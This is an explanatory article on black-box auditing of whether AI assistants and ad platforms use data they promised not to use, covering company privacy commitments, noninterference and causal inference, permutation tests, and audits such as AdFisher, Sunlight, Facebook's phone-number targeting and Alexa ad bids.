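# Black-box auditing of whether deployed AI systems use information they promised not to use

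## What counts as using information a system promised not to use?

Companies that run AI systems and online platforms often promise that those systems won't learn from or act on certain information, and outsiders mostly have to take the promise on trust. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), announced that several global technology companies had planned to train AI models on data from private message services and had now committed not to. The data would have come through AI agents and similar tools, which act for a user and can be connected to the user's email or messaging account. The Commission supervises these companies for the whole European Union under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and holds that training on private communications breaches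 that law. It also raised the position of third parties, who probably don't know that the friend they are writing to has connected an agent.

Outsiders have little information with which to check these commitments. Neither the statement nor Telecompaper's trade-press report on it, *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*, names the companies, and the Commission did not publish the wording of the commitments. The Commission is less strict about health records and other "special category" data, which companies may train on only if they fully comply with the GDPR. It can take further regulatory action if a company breaks its commitment, but in an earlier case it asked the company to assess itself. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), it required LinkedIn to report within five months on how well its safeguards were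 working. The Commission added that it had not found the training compliant.

A user, a journalist or an academic receives no such report. They can only open accounts, send messages and observe the responses. Such a test is a *black-box audit*, in which the auditor can send inputs to a system and observe its outputs but cannot see its code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), logs or training data. Whether such an audit can show a breach depends first on what the company promised not to do.

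### What the promises forbid

Current promises forbid five things: training on information, retaining it, targeting ads with it, letting people review it, and drawing on it when answering.

Google's promise not to train on users' email and photos covers only direct training. In January 2026 the company began to let US subscribers connect Gmail and Google Photos to its assistant, Gemini, and Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly" on the inbox or the photo library. Google says that the equivalent feature in its search engine answers questions using summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from the user's mail, and that it trains its generative models on these after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. If an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself. Disconnecting the mailbox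 does not remove this material from the user's search history, and Google may continue to train on it. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* quotes the same wording about summaries and excerpts from Google's documentation for the Gemini apps. An auditor who found a sentence from a private email in a later Gemini model would therefore not have shown that Google broke this promise, since the sentence could have entered the training data as an excerpt.

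The promise that covers an email can also depend on which service receives it. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* states that Google does not train generative models on content used by the Gemini features built into Gmail. If the owner of a personal account shares the same email with the Gemini apps or Search, the terms of those services apply, and they allow training.

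A provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request is usually called *zero data retention*. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI makes this promise to eligible customers of its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to its models. The promise does not cover every customer or all data. OpenAI tells developers that by default it keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, and that a customer needs prior approval to have its content left out of them. Even for approved customers, several functions, including file storage and batch processing, may keep content. For up to 24 hours, a cache may hold encrypted intermediate results computed from a prompt. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. After written notice to a particular customer, it may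 withdraw the arrangement for certain models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

The ad-targeting promise in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* depends on a setting. When a user on the Free or Go plan turns ad personalisation off, OpenAI can still choose ads using the current conversation and the user's general location and language, but not other conversations, past interactions with ads, or stored ad topics. A tent ad below an answer about tents is then consistent with the promise, but the same ad is at least suspicious if the user's only mention of tents was in last week's chat.

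According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it (updated in October 2026), Google does not use temporary chats to improve its AI with the help of human reviewers. It keeps these chats for 72 hours and may still use them, with human help, to protect itself, its users and the public. A Google contractor can therefore read a temporary chat for safety reasons without breaking this promise. Google makes a broader promise to business customers of Google Workspace that nobody outside the customer's own domain will review their content without permission.

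The last kind of promise concerns what the system uses when it answers. Connecting Gmail to Gemini is off by default, and Woodward tells users that they can hold a temporary chat without personalisation, or regenerate a reply without it. The promise on sensitive topics is weaker. Gemini "aims to avoid" unprompted assumptions about a user's health, though it will discuss health if the user asks. A single unprompted remark about an illness would therefore miss that aim without breaking a promise. Google also warns that Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion of an email from Gmail, so an auditor who sees a deleted email surface the next morning cannot conclude that a promise was broken.

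### Access, storage, use and disclosure

These promises can concern four events that people easily confuse. *Access* means that a system or a person opens the information. *Storage* means that a copy is kept. *Use* means that the information affects what the system does, whether through training, retrieval, personalisation or ad targeting. *Disclosure* means that somebody outside the company receives it. A company's promise usually covers only one or two of these events, but the GDPR covers all four. The glossary of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) lists storing, consulting, using and disclosing as examples of "processing".

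Suppose Maria emails her brother Tom that she is expecting a baby, and Tom has connected an AI agent to his mailbox. If the agent opens the email while looking for a train ticket, finds nothing relevant, keeps no copy and answers exactly as it would have anyway, it has only accessed the information. If a copy sits in an encrypted backup that no program or employee ever opens, the information has only been stored. If the provider's software passes a bundle of Tom's mail, unopened, to an outside contractor and keeps nothing, the information has only been disclosed.

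Use is harder to isolate because something has to read the email first, but that may have happened long before. Suppose the provider trained a model on Maria's email in spring, deleted every copy, and lost its access when Tom disconnected the mailbox. The email can still shape the model's answers in autumn, which is use without access, storage or disclosure at that point.

Advertising shows the difference between using information and disclosing it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes a system that matches ads to the topics of a user's chats without passing those topics to advertisers. The company can truthfully promise that advertisers never see a conversation, even though the conversation affects which ad appears. A user who takes "we don't share your chats" to mean "my chats don't affect my ads" has misunderstood the promise.

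### Direct use and use through a proxy

A company may also benefit from forbidden information without accessing it directly. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "use privacy" for norms about what a system may do with information, as distinct from what information it may have. Its running example is the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' shopping to predict who was pregnant and marketing baby products to those customers.

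A retailer makes *direct use* of pregnancy status if it takes the status from its pharmacy's prescription records and chooses ads based on it. An outside experiment can detect this by changing the status, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the ads change. If the retailer instead chooses ads based on purchases of prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, it uses a *proxy*, which is permitted data so closely tied to the forbidden information that it can stand in for it. A rule that picks customers by a mix of products unrelated to pregnancy does not use pregnancy status, even though someone could have worked it out from the same shopping records.

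To separate these cases, Datta and colleagues look inside the program for an intermediate step with two properties. Its result must be strongly associated with the protected information, and it must influence the final output. They measure the association between the step's result X and the protected information Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H stands for uncertainty in bits, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Suppose every customer at a shop buys one of four equally common products, two bought only by pregnant customers and two only by other customers. A step that checks for either of the "pregnant" products scores 1. A step that checks for one product from each group scores 0. The full record of which product the customer bought scores 0.5, because it reveals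 whether the customer is pregnant, but knowing that still leaves two possible products. The measure has to account for both directions because almost anything can be predicted from enough data about a person, so nearly every model would fail a one-way test.

Influence is the probability that the program's output for one person changes when the analyst replaces a step's result for that person with the result for another person chosen at random. A program counts as using a proxy when at least one step reaches the chosen thresholds on both measures.

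The hardest case is masked use. Imagine that half of all customers look at ads and half ignore them, whether pregnant or not. The retailer sends baby advertisements to pregnant customers who look at ads and also to the other customers who ignore them. Half of each group now receives the advertisements, and an auditor who compares the two rates finds no difference. An auditor who could set both purchases and attention would discover that purchases matter, but they matter under the harmless rule too. More queries do not remove the difficulty. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use that considers only which outputs follow from which inputs can meet four modest conditions together:

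- a forbidden input that affects the output counts as use;
- so does a perfect predictor of it, computed from other data;
- adding an input that has no effect changes nothing;
- inputs independent of the forbidden information can never amount to use.

Their own detection method therefore needs the program's code and a dataset that records the protected information, and it assumes that the company is not trying to evade detection.

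Whether proxy use breaks a promise is a separate question, which they leave to human judgement. A lender, for example, may have good reason to look at income even where income is a proxy for health. Most company promises name a source of data, such as the inbox or past chats, but do not mention what the company might infer from other sources. If Tom sees advertisements for prams, the cause may be Maria's email or the baby blanket he bought last week.

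### What an outsider can measure

An auditor without inside access can still create accounts, decide what each one contains, repeat a question a thousand times and compare the results. But they can find a breach only if it affects an output, and the five kinds of promise differ greatly in this respect.

| What the promise forbids | What a breach could change on the outside |
|---|---|
| Drawing on information when answering | The answer, usually at once |
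| Ad targeting | The mix of ads, which also shifts for many other reasons |
| Training | The answers of a later model, perhaps only faintly |
| Retention | Nothing, unless somebody later uses the copy |
| Human review | Nothing, unless the reviewer acts on what they read |

An auditor's best hope of detecting retention or human review is to plant a secret, such as a unique link, whose later use reveals the hidden copy.

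Even when a breach has a visible effect, chance can produce a similar one, so auditors rely on statistics. Suppose a provider promises not to use private messages to target ads. The auditor sets up ten pairs of *sock puppets*, fake accounts that the auditor controls and gives a chosen history. The accounts in each pair are alike except that one, picked by a coin toss, receives an email like Maria's. After a week, the auditor records which account in each pair saw more pram ads, breaking ties with another coin toss.

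The *null hypothesis* is that the system did not use the information. If it holds, the account with the email has a probability of one half of coming out ahead in each pair. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the account with the email comes out ahead in nine of ten pairs, the p-value is the probability of getting at least nine heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, ten have exactly nine heads and one has ten, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

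If the auditor decides beforehand to report use whenever the count reaches nine, then 1.1% is also the test's *false positive rate*, which is how often it reports use when there is none. Its *power* is the chance that it detects use when there is some. Suppose that real targeting would put the account with the email ahead in 80% of pairs. The count would then reach nine only 38% of the time, so the test would miss most such violations. Lowering the threshold to eight raises the power to 68%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 5.5%. Collecting more data is better because it can improve both. With thirty pairs and a threshold of twenty-two, the power is 87% and the false positive rate is 0.8%.

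A company can be much more than 1.1% likely to be innocent even when the test gives a p-value of 1.1%. Suppose an auditor runs the ten-pair test on 1,000 systems, ten of which use private messages. The test will flag about four of those ten and about eleven of the 990 that don't, so nearly three in four accusations will be false.

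## How can an experiment from outside show that information was used?

In the test with pram ads, a coin toss decided which account in each pair received Maria's email. The case against the provider depends on that toss, because it makes it unlikely that any other difference between the fake accounts lines up with the email. The fake Toms also have not bought a baby blanket, as the real Tom had, which could also have prompted the ads. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) gave this reasoning a formal basis in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, where they proved that finding out whether information flows through a system one cannot inspect is a problem of causal inference. An auditor can therefore use the methods of a drug trial.

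### Noninterference and causation

In computer security, a system does not use a secret, or has *noninterference*, if changing the secret input never changes the output that an untrusted user can observe. The computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer introduced the idea for machines that several users share. In an audit, the secret input is the forbidden information, and the output is whatever reaches the auditor's accounts, such as ads or answers.

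Take any two sequences of inputs, a and b. Write L(a) for what remains of a after deleting the forbidden information, and O(a) for the outputs that the auditor observes. The system has noninterference if, for every a and b,

L(a) = L(b) implies O(a) = O(b)

In words, inputs that differ only in the forbidden information lead to the same outputs. Ad systems and language models behave partly at random, so Tschantz and colleagues use a version in which O(a) stands for the probabilities of all possible outputs. Under this version, two accounts can see different ads even if the system did not use the email, as long as the email did not change those probabilities.

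A developer can check whether a system uses a secret by reading the program, or by resetting it and running it again with a different secret. An outsider can do neither. By the time of a second run, the ad system has a record of the first, and advertisers have changed their bids. An outside test therefore cannot establish with certainty that a system uses the secret or that it does not. Suppose an auditor concludes from a series of inputs and outputs that a system uses the secret. Another system could produce the same outputs whatever anyone types, without using the secret, and the auditor would wrongly reach the same conclusion because the records would be identical. An auditor who concludes that a system does not use the secret could also be wrong, because the system might use it only on an input the auditor never sent.

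An auditor can still reach a conclusion with high probability by testing whether the forbidden information has a causal effect on the system's output. In Judea Pearl's theory, X has an effect on Y if *setting* X to different values, with the other stated conditions fixed, changes the probabilities of Y. Observing X is not enough. For example, people who receive emails about babies also tend to shop for baby products, so either could explain the ads they see. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system violates noninterference exactly when the forbidden input has an effect, in Pearl's sense, on the observable output for some fixed sequence of the other inputs. Any valid test for a causal effect is therefore also a test of whether the system used the information.

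The remaining obstacle, which drug trials also face, is that no account can both receive the email and not receive it. Each fake Tom belongs to one of four types: he would see a pram ad in either case, in neither case, only with the email, or only without it. The auditor observes one outcome per account and so can't tell which type it is. But if the system ignores the email, only the first two types exist. Suppose ten accounts with the email all see a pram ad and ten accounts without it see none. Either the email mattered, or the accounts that were going to see the ad anyway all happened to be in the first group and the rest in the second. An auditor who assigned the emails at random can calculate how improbable that split would be.

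### Running the experiment

The auditor first creates accounts that are as similar as possible, with the same type of browser, the same location and no history, and keeps their cookies and stored data separate. The auditor then randomly chooses which accounts receive the forbidden information. These are the treated accounts, and the rest are controls. The controls should also receive something, such as an email of the same length from the same sender about a broken boiler. Next, all the accounts do the same thing at the same time, such as reloading a news page ten times, while the auditor's software records every ad.

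To compare the groups, the auditor needs a *test statistic*, a single number that should be large if the system used the information. One example is the number of pram ads shown to the treated group minus the number shown to the control group. The choice of statistic strongly affects whether the test detects that use. Tschantz and colleagues ran an experiment twenty times, each time with ten browsers, five of which had visited car websites. A statistic that counted car-related ads gave a significant result, meaning a p-value below 5%, in eighteen of the twenty runs. A cruder one, which recorded only whether each browser had seen any such ad, gave no significant results. They recommend using a pilot study to find a good statistic and collecting fresh data for the real test.

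The *permutation test* then turns the statistic into a p-value. If the email made no difference, each account would have seen the same ads whichever group the draw put it in, so the labels "treated" and "control" would be arbitrary. The auditor can therefore reshuffle the labels in every possible way and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these reshuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the one observed.

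Suppose four treated accounts saw 9, 7, 6 and 3 pram ads, and four controls saw 4, 2, 1 and 0. The treated accounts saw 25 in total and the controls saw 7. There are 70 ways to divide eight accounts into two groups of four, and only one other division gives the treated group a lead at least as large. It swaps the 3 and the 4, which makes the totals 26 and 6. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%.

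The number of accounts limits how strong the evidence can be. Ten treated and ten control accounts can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways. If every treated account saw more pram ads than every control, only the actual split gives so large a gap, and the one-sided p-value is 1/184,756, or about 0.000005. With three accounts in each group there are only 20 splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, even with perfect separation. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an earlier method for studying Google's ads compared three browsers, which rules out any p-value below about 0.17. The ten-pair test with Maria's email is also a permutation test, but its labels can swap only within a pair.

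A few accounts can collect hundreds of ads, but those ads should not be counted as separate observations, because the auditor randomised accounts and the ads that one account sees are related to each other. Tschantz and colleagues repeated their car experiment twenty times with two groups that had both done nothing, so any significant result was a false positive. The permutation tests each gave one, which is about what a 5% false positive rate predicts. A standard chi-squared test, which treated the ads as independent, gave twelve.

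The same procedure works on text. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing one answer with the secret to one without it proves little. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) draw many answers to each of two prompts and measure how similar the answers are in meaning, within the first set and between the two sets. They then shuffle the answers between the sets and recompute the comparison. This needs no further calls to the model, which are usually the main expense.

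### AdFisher

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes the first large application of the method, which used a tool called AdFisher to study Google's advertising. Google's Ad Settings page showed users some of the interests and demographic details Google had inferred about them and let them edit these. The experiments tested whether the page was complete and whether changing it had any effect. In 21 experiments, 17,370 simulated users collected more than 600,000 ads.

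Each simulated user was a browser with no history. The researchers' hardware could run only ten browsers at once, so they worked in blocks of ten. They randomly assigned half of each block to the treatment and compared browsers only within the same block. After the treatment, the browsers collected text ads from a news site, usually the *Times of India*.

Nobody knew in advance which ads would differ, so AdFisher used machine learning to find out. In a typical experiment with 100 blocks, it used the ads from 900 browsers to train a classifier, a program that predicts a browser's group from its ads. It then applied the classifier to the remaining 100 browsers and used the number of correct predictions as the test statistic. If the treatment had no effect, the classifier should be right about half the time. Because it was not trained on these browsers, it could not succeed by memorising chance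 patterns in the training data. The ten test blocks allow about 10²⁴ reassignments, so AdFisher drew a million at random instead of going through them all.

In one experiment, half the browsers visited 100 websites about substance abuse while the others waited. The classifier then identified the groups with 81% accuracy, and the p-value was below 0.00005 after correction for the number of experiments. The browsers that had visited the sites saw more than 3,300 ads for Watershed, a rehabilitation centre, which made up about 16% of their ads, while the other browsers saw none. Yet Ad Settings listed no interests for any of the 500 browsers that had visited the sites. The researchers found the effect again in three more experiments, including one on the *Guardian*'s website. Visits to websites about disability also changed the ads, but the experiments on mental disorders, infertility and adult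 websites were inconclusive.

The best-known result concerned gender. The researchers set half the browsers to "female" and half to "male" on the settings page, then sent all of them to job websites. In May 2014 the classifier reached 93% accuracy, mainly because of ads for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. These ads appeared 1,852 times in the "male" browsers and 318 times in the "female" browsers. In July the same experiment gave 55% accuracy and no significant result. Appearances of the coaching ads had fallen from 2,170 to 48, although all 48 were in "male" browsers.

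The settings did give users some control. After the researchers removed an interest in dating from half the browsers, those browsers saw 34 ads with dating-related words, while the others saw 109.

Simulations later supported AdFisher's reliability when it reports a difference. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of privacy tools using Information Flow Experiments*, Datta, Datta and colleagues generated artificial data with no effect and estimated false positive rates between 1.3% and 2.2%, below the 5% the test allows. Real ads may follow more complicated patterns than the simulated data, but the permutation test's guarantee depends on random assignment and the auditor's discipline, not on the shape of the data.

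### What can break the inference

Accounts that share a system can affect one another. When Tschantz and colleagues ran a browser alongside seven others, it received fewer different ads than when it ran alone, 25 instead of 37 in one trial and 33 instead of 46 in another. Many standard tests assume that accounts do not affect one another. The permutation test remains valid when they do, because its null hypothesis is that the information had no effect on any account. As *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (2015) explains, this hypothesis fixes what every account would have received under every possible assignment, including any influence from its neighbours. The auditor can therefore still compute an exact p-value.

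Interference distorts the measured size of the effect. If a pram maker has paid for only a hundred ads and the treated accounts are shown most of them, the controls see fewer than they would have without the experiment, so the gap between the groups overstates the email's effect on an ordinary user. The p-value is still valid evidence of an effect, but the auditor shouldn't present the gap as the effect's typical size.

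One action can also affect the next within a single account. According to *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), a Google search in 2012 could alter the results of the following search for up to ten minutes. For example, a search for "hawaii" affected a later one for "urban outfitters". The remedy was to wait at least eleven minutes between searches. Hoang et al. (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, used the same interval. They also had all accounts search at the same moment and sent every request to one fixed Google server address, in case different servers held different versions of the index.

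Simultaneous searches also control for changes over time. Tschantz and colleagues reloaded a *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times in each of two browsers, at one-minute intervals, and each browser received one set of ads for a while before switching to another. If an auditor ran all the treated accounts on Monday and all the controls on Tuesday, a pram sale that ended on Monday night would look like use of the email. Running both groups together in blocks, as AdFisher did, rules out this explanation.

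A finding can go out of date even if the experiment used blocks. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated fake-account studies after three years and found that the platform's behaviour had changed significantly. AdFisher's gender result had faded within two months. An experiment shows only what a system did during the test, so a claim about what the system does now requires a new experiment.

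A third danger is an unintended difference between the groups. If a scientist handles only the mice that receive a drug, any harm may come from the handling rather than the drug. In AdFisher's website experiments, the control browsers sat idle while the treated browsers visited 100 sites, which also covered subjects other than the one being tested. The results show that visiting those sites changed the ads, but they cannot show that an interest in the topic caused the change. The gender experiment was cleaner because the browsers differed in only one setting. In the test of Maria's message, the boiler email is likewise meant to prevent unintended differences.

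Behaviour can introduce such a difference too. An auditor who scripts a "65-year-old" account and a "25-year-old" account may have them follow different people, and the platform may then respond to what they do instead of their age. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having a language model operate 1,120 accounts on the social network X. They wrote 14 personas and gave each one 80 accounts with identical instructions. Within a persona, they varied only the birth date, a display name that suggested a gender, or the apparent location. The model had to apply the same rule in every account and be realistic enough to trigger personalisation, but it did not have to imitate a person perfectly.

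Even a trivial difference in wording can change a language model's answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small open model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two versions of the question that differed in little more than the full stops in the initials. The share of "yes" answers was about 87% for one and 95% for the other. With 168,700 answers to each, a standard test gave a p-value near zero. The difference was real, but it had nothing to do with any fact about Fisher. They propose writing a set of neutral rewordings and reporting an effect only if the answers to the test prompt differ by more than a set margin from the answers to every rewording. This lowers the test's power, because adding rewordings makes it more likely that the answers to one of them will match those to the test prompt by chance.

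Finally, an auditor can mislead readers by reporting only some results. Someone who runs twenty independent tests on a system that doesn't use the forbidden information, each with a 5% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Publishing only that result would make it look as if the system used the information. Trying several test statistics on the same data and reporting only the most significant also makes a false positive more likely.

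The first remedy is to report every test and correct for their number. AdFisher used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 5%. Of eight experiments on whether Ad Settings was complete, the *Guardian* experiment had the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.0075. Multiplying it by four gives 0.03, so the result remains significant. The next p-value, 0.053 for the mental disorders experiment, becomes 0.159 when multiplied by three, so that result is not significant. The gender result also remains significant after correction, although it was the only significant one of five.

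Correcting for multiple tests can remove an apparent discovery. Morosini and colleagues tested 18 average effects of age, gender and location, and found two with p-values below 5%, where chance alone would produce about one. Neither was still significant after they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

Corrections only cover the tests an auditor reports, so the second remedy is to publish the plan before collecting the data. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars, registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance. Such a plan does not prevent coding errors, however. A preliminary analysis had found a significant positive association with a venue's presence in third-party data, with an odds ratio of 1.70 (1 would mean no association). After the researchers fixed errors in how their software matched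 business names, the ratio fell to 0.84 and was no longer significant. The errors had been more common for venues missing from the third-party data. An auditor should therefore check the code that labels ads or answers as carefully as the experiment itself.

### What the result leaves open

A well-run experiment that finds a difference shows that the forbidden information was used somewhere in the system, but finding no difference does not show that it went unused. To prove noninterference from outside, an auditor would have to try every possible input and every possible test statistic. For instance, AdFisher's default classifier looks for ads that are more common in one group, and in simulations by Datta, Datta and colleagues it almost never detected a difference between groups that differed only in how much their members varied.

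Effects can also cancel out in an average. Morosini and colleagues found no average effect on X that remained significant after correction, but 26 of 252 effects on particular personas had p-values below 5%, about twice as many as chance would produce. A joint test for each of the six kinds of content they measured, such as political or toxic posts, confirmed that the signals mattered. The same change of age, gender or location pushed the content in opposite directions for different personas. A sound report of a null result therefore claims only that the experiment found no evidence of an effect. *Information Flow Experiments to study Online Personalization*, by Datta, Tschantz and Datta, reports that search activity affected the "Suggested for you" stories in Google News, but that there was "no evidence of personalization otherwise".

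Even a clear difference does not identify who used the information. Google chooses ads based partly on advertisers' bids, which an outsider can neither see nor hold fixed. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as one combined system. That makes the experiment possible, but its conclusion applies only to the combined system. Google might pass the information to an advertiser without using it to choose ads, and the advertiser might then change its bid, which alters the ad shown.

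Datta and colleagues concluded that they could not assign blame for the rehabilitation ads. The treated browsers had visited 100 websites, including Watershed's, and the researchers suspected remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to show ads to people who have visited its site. Google's policy prohibited advertisers from doing this on the basis of health information. If Watershed had set up such a campaign, it had broken Google's rule and Google had failed to enforce it. If Google's software had matched the ads to the visitors without Watershed's knowledge, Google was responsible. The browsers would have seen the same ads in both cases.

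## Have advertising systems been caught using data they said they would not use?

AdFisher could not show whether Google or an advertiser was responsible for the rehabilitation ads, because both take part in the ad market. A later audit of Facebook avoided this problem by testing a step that only Facebook controlled. It found unusually strong evidence of undisclosed data use, and a regulator later acted against the same practice.

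### Phone numbers given for security

Facebook encouraged users to add a phone number to their accounts so that it could text them a code when they logged in. It presented the number as a security measure. Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Sources of PII Used in Facebook's Targeted Advertising*, tested whether advertisers could also reach people through it. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information.)

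Facebook let advertisers upload lists of phone numbers or email addresses, matched them to its users, and showed a rounded estimate of the audience's size. Rounding normally hides whether any one person was matched, but the researchers built lists whose size was at a rounding boundary, so that one more match would change the estimate. They gave an account a phone number for security only, added that number to the list and checked whether the estimate changed. A change meant that Facebook had matched the number to a user and would let advertisers target that user with it.

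The security numbers became available to advertisers within weeks, as did numbers that users had never given to Facebook but that a friend had uploaded with an address book. Chance and proxies can hardly explain this result, because a phone number is unique, the auditor knows where it has been shared, and advertisers' bids don't affect whether it matches. The audit did not measure how often advertisers used the numbers, but the journalist Kashmir Hill showed in Gizmodo in 2018 that they could. She aimed an ad at the office landline of Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, who had never given Facebook that number, and he saw the ad within hours.

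Facebook replied that it was clear about using the information people provided to personalise its service, including ads. But in July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in a complaint that Facebook had not told users it would also use phone numbers given for security to target ads. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle this and many other allegations, and the order bars it from using such numbers for ads. Twitter admitted a similar practice in October 2019 and agreed in 2022 to pay $150 million.

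### Sensitive emails and Gmail ads

Until November 2014, Gmail chose ads based on the content of users' emails. On a Gmail help page, Google promised not to choose ads using "sensitive information", such as a user's health, religion, race, sexual orientation or certain financial matters. In *Sunlight*, Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues tested this promise with 119 Gmail accounts.

AdFisher needs a separate experiment for each thing it varies, which is impractical for hundreds of topics. Sunlight varies all the topics at once. The researchers wrote more than 300 short emails on subjects ranging from cars to religion, and sent each one to each account with a probability of 20%. Every account therefore held a random mix, so the same account could be a control for one email and a treated account for another. Over 33 days their software recorded almost 25 million displays of 19,543 different ads.

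Sunlight then divides the accounts into two sets. It runs a regression on the first set to look for the few emails that best predict which accounts see a given ad, and tests that guess on the second set. Suppose ten accounts in the second set saw an ad for a clinic, and all ten contained an email about depression. If the email had no connection with the ad, each account would have had a 0.2 probability of containing it, so the p-value is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Sunlight corrects the p-values for the number of guesses it has tested.

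A significant result can still include an email unrelated to the ad. If the regression wrongly adds a second email to the guess, the claim becomes that accounts with *either* email see the ad. An unconnected account would have at least one of the two with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Ten such accounts would all meet that condition with probability 0.36¹⁰, or about 0.00004, which can easily remain significant after the correction. When Lecuyer and colleagues inspected 100 of the most confident findings from Gmail and a companion experiment on websites, many of the errors they found were of this kind.

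Sunlight classified 2,890 of the Gmail ads, or 15%, as targeted. Some targeted emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money troubles. Emails about other sensitive subjects, such as fatal diseases, attracted no targeted ads. A user would have had difficulty noticing the targeting. On the day the researchers examined most closely, half of the targeted ads appeared beside emails they did not target at least 48% of the time.

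These results are good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence about any single ad. The correction allows up to 5% of findings to be false on average, or about 145 of the 2,890. The p-values also assume that accounts do not affect one another, which the permutation test does not require. For their sensitive examples, the researchers therefore preferred ads with plenty of data or ads Sunlight had detected on several days. They also checked the method on recommendations from Amazon and YouTube, because both sites tell users why they see an item. Every link Sunlight reported there was correct, but it found only about half of the real ones.

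Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that the ads appeared to contradict Google's statement, but they could not tell whether an advertiser had chosen the sensitive topic or an algorithm had learned it from earlier clicks. Nobody could repeat the experiment because Google shut down this form of Gmail advertising while the researchers were still collecting data.

Auditors can sometimes determine who chose the targeting from records that the platform publishes. The social network X has an ad repository that lists the keywords advertisers used. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) reports, based on these records, that major brands targeted people by political opinion, religion, health and sexual orientation. The energy company TotalEnergies, for example, excluded users interested in Green politicians and environmental activists. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans platforms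 from targeting ads by profiling people with such data. The repository is incomplete, however. AI Forensics' *How 𝕏 Lets Brands Target Your Sensitive Data* reports that X archives supplied by users revealed further targeting options, such as conversation topics and resemblance to an account's followers.

### Why bids can reveal what ads do not

An ad system can use forbidden information without changing the ad a person sees. Suppose Maria's email leads a pram maker to raise its bid for an ad slot on Tom's screen from 1 to 2, but a bank bids 3. Tom sees the bank's ad either way, so an auditor could detect the email's effect by recording bids but not by recording only ads.

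Some websites make this possible through *header bidding*, in which the auction for an ad space runs inside the visitor's browser. Each advertiser bids a price per thousand views, and an auditor's software can read all the bids, including the losing ones. By using bids, the auditor also avoids having to judge whether an ad for, say, a dehumidifier is related to a user's interest in health. Earlier studies found that advertisers tend to bid more for users they know something about.

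This approach cannot cover the many auctions that run on a company's servers, where no outsider can see the bids. Prices also depend on the day, the website and the position on the page, so the accounts must visit the same pages at the same time.

#### Alexa

Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, used advertising bids to test whether Amazon was targeting ads based on Alexa commands without disclosing it. Amazon's policies disclosed that it collected the commands, but neither the general privacy policy nor the pages about Alexa mentioned ad targeting. Amazon had not promised to keep the commands out of advertising.

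The researchers set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address. Nine of them each got the 50 most-reviewed "skills", or voice apps, from one category, such as fashion, dating or pets. The tenth, the control, had none. A computer voice then spoke each skill's sample commands. Browsers logged into the ten accounts visited the same websites and recorded advertisers' bids.

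Before the computer voice spoke any commands, bids did not differ discernibly between the accounts. Afterwards, the median bid was 0.030 for the control account and between 0.057 and 0.156 for the other nine. Six of the nine differences were significant after correction. The study's best-known figure, bids "as much as 30×" higher, compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average bid. The overall difference between those two accounts was not significant.

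The p-values overstate the evidence because they treat every bid as a separate observation, although the study had only one account for each interest and one control. If the commands had made no difference, the control would still have had the lowest median of the ten accounts one time in ten. There was no difference before the commands, which makes a fluke less likely, but several control speakers would have made the case much stronger.

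More direct evidence came from the data Amazon held on each account, which the researchers requested. Amazon returned advertising interests for only three of the nine accounts, but in two of those the interests plainly matched the spoken commands. The files listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" for the fashion account, and "Home & Kitchen" for the smart-home account. The ads were much harder to interpret. A dehumidifier ad appeared seven times for the health account, which had an air-quality skill, but ads for Amazon's Kindle appeared only for the religion account, for no apparent reason.

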